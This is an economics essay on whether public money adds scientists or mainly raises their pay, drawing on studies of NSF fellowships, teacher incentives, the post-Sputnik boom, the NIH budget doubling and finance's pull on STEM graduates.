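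The fellowship's selection criteria are also poorly suited to bringing in additional people. When NSF revised them in the late 1990s, it told reviewers to consider grades, test scores, references, research plans, experience and benefits to society such as diversity. None of these shows whether an applicant needs the award. A 2002 evaluation found that around 70% of fellows had completed a doctorate within eleven years, a higher rate than for doctoral students in general. But reviewers had picked the fellows because they looked likely to succeed, so the higher rate may not be an effect of the award.

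A better test would compare the later careers of students who barely won with those of students who barely lost, much as the Norwegian study did with university applicants. The two groups are similar enough to make this worth trying. In the 2004 competition, the fifty weakest winners and fifty strongest losers had almost the same quantitative scores, although the winners' verbal scores were noticeably higher.

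At today's rates NSF pays up to $159,000 for each fellow over three years. If one fellow in ten would otherwise have left science, the cost per added researcher would be about $1.6 million. The cost could be lower, because universities may use the money they would have spent on a fellow, from their own funds or a professor's grant, to support another student. The estimate therefore depends as much on whether universities do this as on whether fellows would have left.

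### Debt and the choice of a first job

Two studies of student debt track the jobs people took afterward. *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field, 2009) describes a lottery that New York University's law school used to assign new students to one of two aid packages. One was a loan that the school would repay if the student went into public interest law, such as legal aid. The other paid tuition at the start, but the student had to pay it back if they did not go into public interest law. The packages had the same monetary value. Under either one, a graduate who chose legal aid ended up owing nothing, and one who joined a commercial firm had to cover the cost of tuition.

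Students whose tuition the school paid in advance were 36% to 45% more likely than students with loans to take a first job in public interest law. For example, if 20 of every 100 students with loans took such jobs, 27 to 29 of every 100 with prepaid tuition would. Field's explanation is that people dislike being in debt, even when they can expect someone else to pay it off. Because a lottery assigned the packages, differences in motivation between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

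The experiment had no group without aid, so it cannot show how many lawyers either package added to public interest work. Field's result also concerns first jobs, and lawyers often change jobs once an obligation ends. The experiment does show that a funder who has already decided to spend a given sum may get more from it by paying early and asking for the money back from recipients who don't take the intended jobs than by promising to repay a loan.

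In *Constrained After College*, Rothstein and Rouse studied a highly selective American university that replaced the loans in its financial aid packages with grants in the early 2000s, with no conditions attached. They compared students before and after the change and found that debt led graduates to choose substantially higher-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid work in the public interest. In the standard economic model, graduates who can borrow against future earnings spread the cost of a debt over their lifetimes, so a debt that is small compared with career earnings should barely affect their choice of job. Rothstein and Rouse conclude that recent graduates do not behave this way.

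Debt relief could therefore help any field that pays less than its graduates could earn elsewhere. But it makes every lower-paid job easier to accept, so a funder who wants people in one field will also pay for those who go into others.

### Paying teachers who agree to serve

Between 2000 and 2002 California offered a $20,000 fellowship to strong trainee teachers who agreed to work for four years in schools in the lower half of the state's performance rankings. The state paid the whole sum at the start, and fellows had to return $5,000 for each year they did not serve. Spread over the four years, the fellowship was worth about 15% of a new teacher's salary.

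Steele, Murnane and Willett (2009), in *Do Financial Incentives Help Low-Performing Schools Attract and Keep Academically Talented Teachers?*, estimated the fellowship's effect from the careers of 27,106 trainees, 718 of whom were fellows. All the trainees already had contracts under an older state programme that repaid part of their student loans if they taught in shortage subjects or in schools that found it hard to recruit. The study therefore measures what the fellowship added to loan forgiveness.

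Only people training in the two years when the fellowship existed could win it. If trainees in those years were more likely to work in low-performing schools than similar trainees in the two years before and the year after, the fellowship probably caused the difference. Few trainees won one, so the economists had to scale up the difference. For example, if a tenth of a group won fellowships and the whole group became 2.8 percentage points more likely to work in these schools, each fellowship must have raised its holder's likelihood by 28 points.

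The estimated effect was 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15 to 42. By that estimate, 28 of every 100 fellows went to a low-performing school only because of the award, and the rest would have gone anyway or did not go at all. The program therefore cost about $71,000 per added teacher, before counting repayments by fellows who broke the agreement. Across the confidence interval, the cost ranges from $48,000 to $138,000.

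In a direct comparison, fellows were only 14 points more likely to choose these schools than other trainees with similar records. The larger estimate implies that, without the award, fellows would have been less likely than their peers to choose them. The selection committee had transcripts, references and interviews, and it apparently picked people with good offers elsewhere. Choosing on merit can add recruits when the strongest applicants are the ones with other plans, though that seems less likely in a fellowship for future scientists.

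The first fellows entered the job market around the time the dot-com boom collapsed, and Steele and colleagues recognise that this may have made teaching more attractive to talented graduates whatever the state paid. The fellows were also all training to teach already, and many who changed their plans would presumably have worked in better-performing schools otherwise. Choosing a different school is a smaller change than a physicist would make by leaving physics.

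Among teachers who started in low-performing schools, 75% of both fellows and non-fellows stayed in such schools for at least four years. It is encouraging that the teachers drawn in by money left no sooner than the others, but both groups had a financial reason to stay. Fellows who left early had to repay the fellowship, and the other teachers in the sample were earning loan forgiveness for each year they served. The records stop after four years, so they don't show whether teachers stayed once these incentives ended. California ended the programme in 2002 because of its administrative cost and a state budget shortfall.

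North Carolina offered a bonus of $1,800 a year to qualified teachers of mathematics, science and special education who worked in poor or failing secondary schools. Clotfelter, Glennie, Ladd and Vigdor found that the bonus reduced turnover by 17%, or 5 percentage points, as reported by Steele and her co-authors. The bonus was worth 4% to 5% of an average teacher's salary, so each 1% of extra pay cut departures by about 4%. This is a strong response, but the state also paid teachers who would have stayed anyway. If about 29 of every 100 teachers would have left without the bonus, the state paid 76 teachers, of whom 5 would otherwise have left.

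England pays larger bursaries to trainee teachers in physics and mathematics than in most subjects (£28,000 for courses starting in 2024 and £29,000 for 2025), and recipients do not have to teach afterwards. The government has often changed the amounts for some subjects but not others, which allowed the National Foundation for Educational Research to compare recruitment across subjects. It found that higher bursaries bring in more trainees, with no sign that these trainees are less likely to stay in teaching. The effect seems to last after the payments end, although trainees have also spent a year gaining a skill that is worth most in a school.

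### What keeps people after training ends

Training can keep people in a field even when they entered it for largely unrelated reasons. During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could be drafted, but a research post at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, counted as military service. Doctors who took these posts became known as the Yellow Berets. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied to the programme between 1965 and 1975, and compared those who attended with similar applicants who passed the first screening but did not get a place.

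Doctors who attended were twice as likely to choose a research-focused job after their training, and less likely to move into purely clinical work later in their careers. The effect lasted long after the threat of the draft had ended. NIH chose whom to admit, so some of the difference may reflect qualities the economists could not observe. Still, the programme had a rare advantage for a funder who wants to add researchers, because the draft gave able doctors a strong reason to try research whether or not they had planned to, and some found they wanted to continue. A stipend has to be large, or the alternatives poor, to bring in such people.

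Paid training does little to draw people into a field if the career that follows pays badly, as in geriatric medicine, the care of older patients. In the United States, a doctor qualified in internal or family medicine can become a geriatrician through one more year of salaried training, but many of these training places go unfilled every year. Geriatricians tend to earn less than general physicians, partly because they depend on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, which usually pays doctors less than private insurers do.

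Suppose the extra year of training lowers a doctor's income by $20,000 a year over a 30-year career. Discounted at 5% a year, that loss is worth about $300,000 when the training ends. A $50,000 signing bonus would cover only about a sixth of it. The doctors who enter the specialty anyway are largely those who value the work enough to accept the loss, and creating more training places doesn't increase their number.

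### The NSF fellowship since 2025

NSF has recently changed the number of fellowships much more than their value. It had usually made about 2,000 awards a year, but in April 2025, amid rumours of a deep budget cut, it made only 1,000, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. Some months later it added 500, mostly in subjects the government favoured, such as artificial intelligence and quantum science. In April 2026 it made a record 2,599 awards, from almost 14,000 applicants. NSF says it will award 2,500.

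Although the government wanted more fellows in artificial intelligence and quantum science, both fields' shares of the awards fell in 2026. The number of fellows in artificial intelligence and machine learning rose by 17% to 103, but the whole programme grew by 73%, so their share fell from about 6% to 4%. Quantum science fell from about 2.5% to 2%. Engineering's share rose the most, from 27% to 35%. Biology's recovered from 14% to 19%, still below the 21% to 27% it had received in other years of the past decade.

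The same round closed the competition to second-year graduate students, who had been able to apply for decades. These students were well into their training, so the change probably directs more of the money to people who have not yet committed themselves. But first-year graduate students can still apply, and all applicants must already intend to take a research degree.

The sudden cut in 2025 was close to a natural experiment, unlike the earlier stipend increases. It happened because of the budget, not the quality of that year's applicants, so some students who were turned down in 2025 closely resemble students who won in 2024. Comparing their later careers could show how many people the fellowship keeps in science, if economists account for the other cuts to research funding that hit the 2025 group at the same time.

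NSF expects to make 1,500 Graduate Research Fellowship awards for 2027 (Zhang 2026, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*). The White House asked for deep cuts to the programme in two successive budgets, then proposed expanding it in July 2026. NSF has also removed one field and several sub-fields from the competition, according to its *Additional FAQ*. STEM education, in which NSF made awards in 2026, is no longer listed as an eligible field.

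Freeman and his co-authors estimate that a drop from 2,599 awards to 1,500 would also reduce applications in the following round by about a sixth, or more than 2,000 people, if nothing else changed. The students most likely to stop applying are those who apply only when their chances look good. Students already set on a doctorate lose little by applying, so they may make up more of the remaining pool.

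## Science funding after Sputnik: more scientists or higher pay

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States government spent more on fellowships, which raise students' income while they train, and on research grants and contracts, which raise the number of scientists that universities and firms want to hire. The following years are therefore a large test of whether public money creates scientists or mainly raises the pay of those already at work.

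### What the government paid for

President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, puts the new spending at about $1 billion, or nearly $8 billion in 2011 dollars. Congress restricted the money to fields it considered useful for defence, such as science, mathematics, engineering and the study of foreign regions. In its first four years the Act funded 7,000 graduate fellowships, aid for half a million undergraduates, and grants to universities and states.

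American universities had been awarding about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. Kaiser therefore estimates that the Act's 1,750 fellowships a year increased the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences by 70%. The Act must have added fewer than 1,750 researchers a year, because some fellows studied foreign regions, some presumably never finished, and others would have found funding elsewhere.

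NSF expanded its own Graduate Research Fellowship more slowly. Freeman and colleagues count 500 to 600 awards a year in the 1950s, around 1,000 in the 1960s with a peak of 1,373 in 1966, and about 500 again in the 1970s. The number of science graduates had grown, so the later awards reached a much smaller share of them. NSF's awards fell from 5.4 per thousand bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 1952 to 1956 to 2.2 per thousand in 2000 to 2004, and most of the drop came abruptly around 1970.

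The government was also buying far more research. It founded NASA in 1958 and in 1961 set out to land astronauts on the Moon, and Apollo contractors needed many of the same engineers and physicists as missile and aircraft makers. According to Romer, scientists and engineers in R&D grew from about 0.3% of the American labour force in 1950 to 0.8% in the late 1960s. Their number rose from about 200,000 to more than 600,000, so over those two decades the money cannot all have gone into raises. Their share of the labour force did not grow further during the rest of the century.

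### The alarm over Soviet graduates

Politicians justified the Act by citing a shortage of scientists, but the evidence for one was poor. Two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, had written long reports on Soviet education. DeWitt's totals seemed to show that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States. Both men warned against such comparisons, and Korol refused to print the two countries' figures side by side, partly because many Soviet students earned their degrees by correspondence and never worked in a laboratory.

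Newspapers, officials and physicists repeated the ratio without the warnings, before and after Sputnik. The physicist Hans Bethe used it in radio talks without knowing where it came from. Kaiser went back to DeWitt's tables and found that the ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, with science and mathematics left out. In physics, the United States was producing two graduates for every Soviet one.

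The same thing happened in the 1980s. NSF projected that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010, based on a study that estimated supply but ignored demand. Federal spending rose, physics enrolment nearly returned to its late-1960s peak, and then the Cold War ended. By 2002 the number of new physics doctorates had fallen 26% from its 1990s peak, compared with 10% for science and engineering as a whole. After angry hearings in Congress, NSF lost the division that had made the projection.

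### Growth that was already under way

Physics had been growing fastest before Sputnik. From 1890 to 1941, the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States doubled every thirteen years. From 1945 to 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, nearly twice as fast as in chemistry. Part of this growth came from the more than two million veterans whom the GI Bill helped bring into higher education, and part came from military money. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020), a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, puts the military's share of funding for academic physics research at 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954.

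The time a doctorate takes also limits how much of the growth Sputnik can explain. A student who entered graduate school on one of the Act's first fellowships probably would not have finished before about 1963, so the growth in doctorates up to then came mostly from earlier decisions. The baby boom did not reach American colleges until 1964, when first-year enrolment jumped 37%. Few of those students could have finished a doctorate before the number awarded in physics peaked in 1971, though their enrolment did create teaching jobs.

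In the decade after Sputnik, physics doctorates in Britain grew at the same rate as doctorates in all subjects, and in Canada they grew almost 20% more slowly than the total. Both countries had university systems similar to the American one and had also trained physicists rapidly just after the war, so the comparison suggests that American policy added physicists in the 1960s. It cannot separate the Act's effect from those of Apollo, military research grants or the draft exemption for science students. The closest match to the American pattern was the Soviet Union, where the number of new physicists entering work grew by 10.7% a year between 1951 and 1974. Competition between the two powers over the whole period may therefore have mattered more than Sputnik alone.

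Within the United States, history is a useful comparison because the Cold War did not prompt calls for more historians. History doctorates also rose quickly in the 1960s and then fell by 39% from their peak. Some of the physics boom was therefore part of a general expansion of universities, although Kaiser regards that expansion as partly a side effect of the alarm over the number of scientists.

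Universities also had to build the capacity to train people. The number of American institutions awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. Money for students would have achieved much less without money for professors and laboratories.

### The collapse around 1970

The government reversed almost all of these policies within a few years. Department of Defense auditors questioned whether basic research at universities had been worth the money, while students protested against the military's presence on campus. Military planners ended draft deferments for undergraduates in 1967 and for graduate students two years later. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a stagnant economy then led to large cuts in spending on defence and education.

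Until the mid-1960s, employers outnumbered applicants at the placement service of the American Institute of Physics. According to a history published by Optica, a society for optics researchers, nearly 1,000 applicants competed for 253 jobs advertised at American Physical Society meetings in 1968, and 1,010 competed for 63 jobs in 1970. More than 1,500 people received physics doctorates in 1968 alone. By 1971, in Kaiser's figures, there were 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs, or about twenty for each. These counts exaggerate the shortage of jobs, because employers also hired people without advertising at meetings, but the change in three years is too large for that to explain.

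Students reacted as they do in the cobweb model. The number of new physics doctorates fell from roughly 1,600 a year at the start of the 1970s to about 1,000 at the end, according to Optica. Kaiser calculates from NSF data that it fell by 47% between the peak and 1980, while the total for all subjects fell by only 8%. Mathematics fell by 42%, chemistry by 31% and engineering by 30%. The subjects that had gained most from the Cold War therefore lost heavily, but other subjects also declined, including history, which fell by 39%.

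Kaiser prefers to call this a speculative bubble, in which alarming reports bring money, the money brings students and publicity, and the growth seems to confirm the reports. The cobweb model instead emphasizes that students misjudge how their own numbers will affect pay. The two accounts are compatible, and neither would have allowed a student who enrolled in 1965 to predict the end of draft deferments or the cuts in military research. A National Research Council panel later concluded that fifty years of attempts had produced no accurate forecasts of the demand for scientists with doctorates.

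### Why extra research money raises pay first

When the government suddenly buys more research, most of the people who will do it in the first few years have already finished training. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and each year 600 leave and 600 new PhDs replace them. Pay then rises permanently by 10%, and 20% more students start a doctorate as a result, an entry elasticity of 2. Each doctorate takes six years.

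| Years after the raise | Added researchers | Supply elasticity for the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | about 530 | 0.5 |
| 20 | about 1,210 | 1.2 |
| Eventually | 2,000 | 2 |

Students responded strongly to pay from the start, but an economist who looked at the field after five years would conclude that pay had no effect. Employers can only bid against each other for the same researchers unless they can recruit from abroad or from neighbouring fields, as computing firms did, or persuade people to retire later.

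Goolsbee tested whether this happens in the United States by comparing the pay of scientists and engineers with changes in government R&D spending over time. The occupation and earnings data came from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. Romer points out that direct government spending suits this test better than tax credits. A firm that claims a credit may have relabelled other costs as research, and the tax authorities reject 20% to 30% of the spending that firms claim.

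Federal R&D spending grew by 11% relative to the size of the economy between 1980 and 1984, during a US military buildup. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the writer Virginia Postrel's website, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such raise. This makes a general boom in technical pay a less likely explanation. But mining, construction and chemicals have their own business cycles, so these engineers are an imperfect comparison.

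If total spending on physicists also rose by 11%, a 6.2% raise would have used up more than half of the increase, leaving enough to employ only about 4.5% more physicists. This rough calculation implies a supply elasticity of about 0.7 over the four years. Other employers of physicists did not necessarily spend more, so total spending probably rose by less than 11%, and the true elasticity was probably lower.

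Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30% to 50% too high. If research spending rises by 10% but higher pay limits the increase in research to 6.7%, an estimate based only on spending overstates the effect by half. On this arithmetic, between a quarter and a third of the extra money goes to higher pay. That is a serious loss, but most of the money still buys research, a milder conclusion than the title of Goolsbee's paper suggests. The share going to pay was evidently higher in the occupations closest to defence.

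Government spending also raises costs for firms that receive none of it. If public contracts raise the salaries of electrical engineers, a computer manufacturer without a contract has to match them, and its own research becomes more expensive. Goolsbee argues that government spending crowds out private invention in this way. An employer that raises pay for a shared pool of staff imposes the same cost on its competitors.

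Higher pay isn't wasted if it eventually brings more graduates into the field. For that to happen, students must hear about the higher pay, universities must have room for them, and the spending must last until they graduate. Romer doubted the first two conditions.

### Romer's case for paying for supply

In 2001 Romer argued that the United States had spent twenty years subsidising the demand for scientists, through tax credits for R&D and grants to firms, while neglecting the supply. These programmes cost between $2 billion and $2.5 billion a year.

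Students had little way of learning about pay. Romer asked a research assistant to begin applications to the ten leading American graduate departments in each of six scientific and technical subjects. None of the 60 departments sent information about graduates' salaries, even after a second request. Seven of ten business schools sent salary information with their application forms. The exercise was small, and doctoral students might have heard about pay from professors, but it undercuts the assumption that a raise for working scientists quickly reaches people who are choosing a career.

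Romer thought that universities were the tighter constraint. A university with a fixed number of professors in each subject has little reason to expand science when more students want to study it, and may instead make science courses harder to pass. Among white American students, 12% arrived at college intending to study natural sciences and 8% graduated in them. For engineering, the figures were 9% and 5%. At 21 selective universities, 54% of grades in mathematics courses just above the introductory level were an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Romer read the low mathematics grades as a sign that departments were turning students away, though they might simply mean that mathematics is difficult.

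The supply of researchers grew, but mainly through immigration. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of Americans receiving doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 8,000 to around 10,000 a year, while the number of foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Firms and laboratories that needed researchers were therefore better off than they would have been with a fixed supply.

Romer argues that the need for research equipment, which manufacturers can supply quickly, does not justify demand subsidies, because equipment made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending in the 1990s and the government could subsidise it directly at far lower cost. A grant that lets one firm hire researchers away from another also does little for the country, unless officials are better than the market at choosing which firm should have them.

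Romer proposed two main ways to increase the supply of scientists and engineers. The government would pay universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering graduate, which would cost $1 billion a year if the annual number rose by 100,000. It would also give students fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, usable at any university and in any technical field. It would offer these to randomly chosen school leavers who had passed an advanced calculus exam, on condition that they first earned a degree in science or engineering.

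Choosing at random who gets the offer is the most useful part of the plan. Almost all of these school leavers would go to college anyway, so comparing those who got the offer with those who did not would directly show how many students the offer moved into science. If one fellow in five would otherwise have left the field, each added graduate student would cost $300,000.

Romer describes the plan as a return to an earlier style of policy, of which the 1958 Act was an example. The main risk, as the years after the Act showed, is that the government trains people for jobs it later stops funding. Extra graduates also hold down pay across the field, which helps employers but makes the subject less attractive to students without a fellowship.

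Romer knew that many scientists with doctorates already could not find the posts they had trained for. The number of people in American universities who had earned a science or engineering doctorate in the previous three years rose from about 17,000 in the early 1980s to 23,000 in 1995. The number with faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500, so the whole increase went into temporary and other posts. He argued that universities were training people only for universities, and that the new money should pay for degrees that lead to research in firms. This would help in fields where firms want such people, and Romer gave bioinformatics as an example. It would do little in a field whose main employer is the government.

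### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress doubled the budget of NIH, which pays for most academic biomedical research, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* reports that biomedical researchers did not foresee the size or speed of the increase. Few students can have enrolled in anticipation of it, so the doubling was close to a natural experiment. It was not a perfect one, because drug companies' research spending also affected demand for biologists in those years.

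New doctorates could not fill the first vacancies, so laboratories recruited postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary posts after their doctorates. Many came from abroad. Pay also rose. In *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013) found that biomedical scientists' pay grew relative to pay in the other jobs that biology and chemistry graduates take.

Blume-Kohout and Clack then measured the effect on graduate enrolment, using annual figures for 1999 to 2010. A 1% rise in biomedical scientists' relative pay went with about 3.4% more new graduate students, a much stronger response than Goolsbee's results suggest. The two findings are compatible because they concern different groups. Goolsbee measured the effect on people already at work, while Blume-Kohout and Clack counted students who would not finish for six years or so. As in the worked example, students can respond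 strongly while the number of working scientists hardly changes.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on twelve years of data, and because a large rise in government spending increased pay, jobs and student funding at the same time. To separate these effects, Blume-Kohout and Clack used drug companies' research spending three and four years earlier, which should affect scientists' pay and job openings without directly funding students. They also found that enrolment followed the job market when students enrolled rather than the market when they would graduate, so students did not foresee the end of the boom.

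Funded places mattered at least as much as pay. Each additional student NIH supported, whether through a fellowship, a training grant or a job in a professor's laboratory, was associated with about one more new student that year. Biomedical departments seem to admit as many people as they can support. If so, there were already enough willing applicants, and the money worked by enlarging training capacity. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, cite more recent work by Shvadron and colleagues in which 10% more public support for graduate training leads to 8% to 9% more doctorates.

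The number of scientists did not rise in proportion to the number of students. Students were less likely to finish within six years when a larger share of them had NIH support. Blume-Kohout and Clack suggest that the additional students were more likely to drop out, and that others stayed in graduate school longer because there was money to support them.

The number of graduates rose only after the money had stopped growing. American universities awarded about 8,500 life-science doctorates a year from 1998 to 2004, throughout the doubling of the NIH budget, and the number then rose to about 12,000 by 2012. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2008) report that NIH spending, adjusted for consumer prices, was 6.6% lower in 2007 than in 2004.

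Permanent posts did not keep up with the number of graduates. The share of life-science graduates who finished without a definite job rose from 27.6% in 1998 to 37% in 2012, though the recession that began in 2007 must have contributed. Among those with a position arranged, the share going to postdoctoral posts rose from 60.9% in 1998 to 70% in 2010. Ginther and Rosenbloom also cite Kahn and Ginther, who found that the share of biomedical postdocs reaching faculty jobs within ten years of their doctorate dropped sharply after 2000. Postdocs who ended up in other jobs earned substantially less than similar graduates who had not done a postdoc.

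Between 2003 and 2006 NIH kept the value of each award steady and cut the number of new awards by 20%. Established researchers who feared losing their laboratories sent in more proposals, and by 2007 they were submitting about two for every award. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* finds that researchers spent more time writing proposals than before the doubling, which left less for research. Freeman and Van Reenen add that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily, without accelerating after 1999. Papers are a crude measure of research, but one might have expected a visible change after the budget grew by 66%, adjusted for rising research costs.

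Some of the difficulties began before the doubling. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. The extra money did not start or reverse that trend.

### When spending stops growing

Posts for newcomers can disappear even if a budget is never cut. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this by comparing scientists with machinery. An expanding factory buys machines to grow and to replace old ones, but once it reaches its target size, it buys only replacements. In the example below, a tenth of a field's researchers leave each year. Funding grows enough to add 100 posts a year for three years and then stays level.

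| Year | Researchers who leave | Posts open to newcomers | Researchers at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 110 | 210 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 120 | 220 | 1,300 |
| 4 and after | 130 | 130 | 1,300 |

In year 4 the field is as large as it has ever been, but has 41% fewer openings than the year before. Students who enrolled in years 1 to 3, when jobs were plentiful, will graduate several years after those openings are gone. In physics around 1970 and in biomedicine after 2004, the government also reduced spending in real terms, which made the job shortage worse.

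Temporary posts absorbed many of the surplus graduates in both cases. The number of American postdocs in higher education grew by 9.9% a year between 1960 and 1967, when a postdoc was usually a short step towards a professorship. It then grew by only about 1% a year until 1979. Almost 40% of people who received doctorates in physics and chemistry in 1972, and nearly 30% of those in the biological sciences, later said they had prolonged a postdoc because they could not find another job. The statistics count these people as researchers, so a funder who looked only at headcount would miss the surplus.

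Students reacted very differently to the two slumps. Physics doctorates nearly halved within a decade, while life-science doctorates kept rising for eight years after the NIH budget stopped growing. One reason is that these life-science graduates had enrolled years earlier. Another is probably that professors with research grants still needed graduate students and postdocs to run their laboratories, and foreign applicants were willing to take the posts. The physics slump also coincided with the end of draft deferments, which removed a reason to stay in graduate school unrelated to careers.

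Freeman and Van Reenen recommend that governments raise research spending gradually. If the field in the table took ten years to add the same 300 posts, openings would rise to 157 a year and then fall to 130, a drop of 17%. Freeman and Van Reenen also suggest that each grant include money for universities to save and use to support researchers when funding levels off. Because Congress decides budgets a year at a time, such a reserve may be easier to arrange than ten years of steady growth.

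## Finance and the question of who leaves science

Governments pay to train scientists but cannot decide where they will work, and economists and politicians have worried more about losing them to finance than to most other employers. Barack Obama wrote in 2016 that too many potential physicists and engineers spent their careers "shifting money around in the financial sector".

*The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) sets out an argument for why finance might draw talented people away from science. Some people are gifted at one thing, such as singing, but others have the general intelligence and energy to reach the top of many occupations. People in the second group go where being slightly better than others pays most. That reward is largest in big markets, in jobs where one person's skill can be applied on a large scale, and under contracts that let people keep much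 of what they bring in. A surgeon can operate for at most sixteen hours a day, but a trader can apply the same judgement to ten million dollars or to a billion.

Murphy and his co-authors distinguish rent seeking, which mainly transfers wealth, from work that creates it. They accept that trading makes prices more accurate, but argue that most of a trader's gains are other people's losses. In their model, each generation of firms starts from the best methods of the previous one, and the ablest person running a firm improves on them. If that person improves methods by 3% in a generation, the economy grows by 3%. If the ablest people become rent seekers and the best manager left can improve methods by only 2%, growth falls to 2% and stays there. When less able managers become rent seekers, the country gets poorer but its growth does not slow.

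"The Allocation of Talent: Implications for Growth" (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) compares economic growth across 91 countries from 1970 to 1985. It uses the share of college students in engineering as a proxy for useful talent and the share in law as a proxy for rent seeking, so its evidence has little to do with finance. A share of engineering students 10 percentage points higher was associated with growth about 0.5 percentage points a year faster. The same difference in the share of law students was associated with growth 0.3 points slower, though that result could be due to chance. In the full sample, the engineering association disappeared after controlling for investment, schooling and political stability.

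The argument holds for science only if finance pays people more than they could earn elsewhere and the extra pay draws them in. Some of them must also be people who would otherwise have made discoveries worth more to society than their work in finance.

### How much more finance pays

Finance has not always paid much more than other industries. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares pay in finance with pay in the rest of the U.S. nonfarm private sector from 1909 to 2006. Until the early 1930s, finance workers earned over 50% more. This advantage shrank after the government regulated banks during the Depression, and had almost disappeared by 1980. It returned as the government removed those rules in the 1980s and 1990s.

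At first, finance was simply hiring better-educated people. Workers in finance earned no more than equally educated workers elsewhere until 1990, but 50% more by 2006. Chief executives in finance earned 250% more than chief executives elsewhere.

The gain to a new graduate was smaller than 50%, because pay in finance had also become less predictable and more of it came late in a career. Economists allow for risk by calculating a certainty equivalent, the steady income a person would value as much as the uncertain one. A job with an even chance of paying $100,000 or $200,000 a year pays $150,000 on average, but someone with the risk aversion that Philippon and Reshef use as an example would value it only as much as a guaranteed $133,000. By this measure, they put the finance premium at 20% to 30%.

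*Careers in Finance* (2026) follows 11,255 American professionals through their online résumés and assigns each job the average pay for that occupation, industry and year. Over the first 20 years, a career that began in asset management or investment banking was worth as much as a guaranteed salary of $113,000 a year, compared with $87,800 in high technology and $72,250 in services. Commercial banks and insurers paid about as much as manufacturers. Because the salaries are averages, the comparison does not show what any one engineer would have gained by going into finance.

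### Whether the extra pay rewards talent

The argument is most worrying if finance pays a premium for ability, because the Roy model then predicts that the strongest people will leave other fields. Economists who have directly measured ability disagree about this.

French engineering schools admit students by their rank in a national exam with more than 80 hours of tests, so a graduate's school is a good guide to ability before training. *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium* (Célérier and Vallée, 2015) sorts the schools into ten levels of selectivity and matches them to pay surveys from 1983 to 2011. Engineers in finance earned 25% more than other engineers. Each step up in selectivity went with 6.5% more pay in finance but only 2% more in other industries. At these rates, an engineer from a school five levels higher would earn about 37% more in finance and 10% more elsewhere.

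Once Célérier and Vallée allow for finance's steeper reward for ability, the remaining pay premium is 2.4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that banks compete hard for able people. In the published version (2019), they add that more able people in finance run larger projects, and that pay rises faster with project size than in other industries.

Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2022), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, studied Sweden's entire workforce from 1990 to 2017. They measured men's ability with the tests the army gave to potential conscripts, and women's with school grades. Finance workers were more able than average throughout the period, but their ability did not improve as their pay rose, either on average or at the top. Pay rose in almost all of the 30 most common finance occupations, including secretaries and doorkeepers. Ability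 and education together explain at most a fifth of the rise in finance workers' relative pay.

Böhm and his co-authors think a better explanation is that financial firms became more profitable and shared the profits with their staff. They estimated how much more people earn when their employer produces more value per worker, and applied the result to the growth of Swedish finance. By their estimate, this sharing explains up to half of the rise.

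The French figures compare engineers with one another, while the Swedish ones cover all finance workers. Both could be right about the level of pay if banks share profits with all their staff but give the most able engineers the most. They still conflict on how pay grew. In France the reward for ability in finance nearly tripled after 1980, whereas in Sweden the finance pay premium did not rise consistently with ability.

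The Swedish study also shows why a large raise may not draw many people out of other fields. Finance's share of Swedish workers stayed roughly the same while its relative pay climbed. If banks offer a limited number of jobs at more than the market wage, more people will want them but no more will get in, so the steady share does not mean that Swedes are indifferent to money or that the supply elasticity is close to zero. Böhm et al. find that people usually enter finance young, and that family and local connections seem to help them get in.

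None of these studies settles whether finance is worth less to society than science. Better technology should have made financial services cheaper, but their cost has stayed at 1.5% to 2% of the assets managed, according to research cited by Böhm and his co-authors. One would expect this if firms were keeping the gains. On the other hand, banks and investors finance new companies and research. Philippon and Reshef say their data cannot show whether financial jobs are socially productive.

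### How many scientists and engineers moved

Marin and Vona (2023), in *Finance and the reallocation of scientific, engineering and mathematical talent*, estimate that finance accounted for 4% of the hours worked by American STEM graduates in 1980 and 6.8% in 2019. For those with postgraduate education, the share rose from 3.5% to 6.9%. Finance's share of all working hours stayed at about 5%, so it was hiring more scientists and engineers without growing much relative to the rest of the economy.

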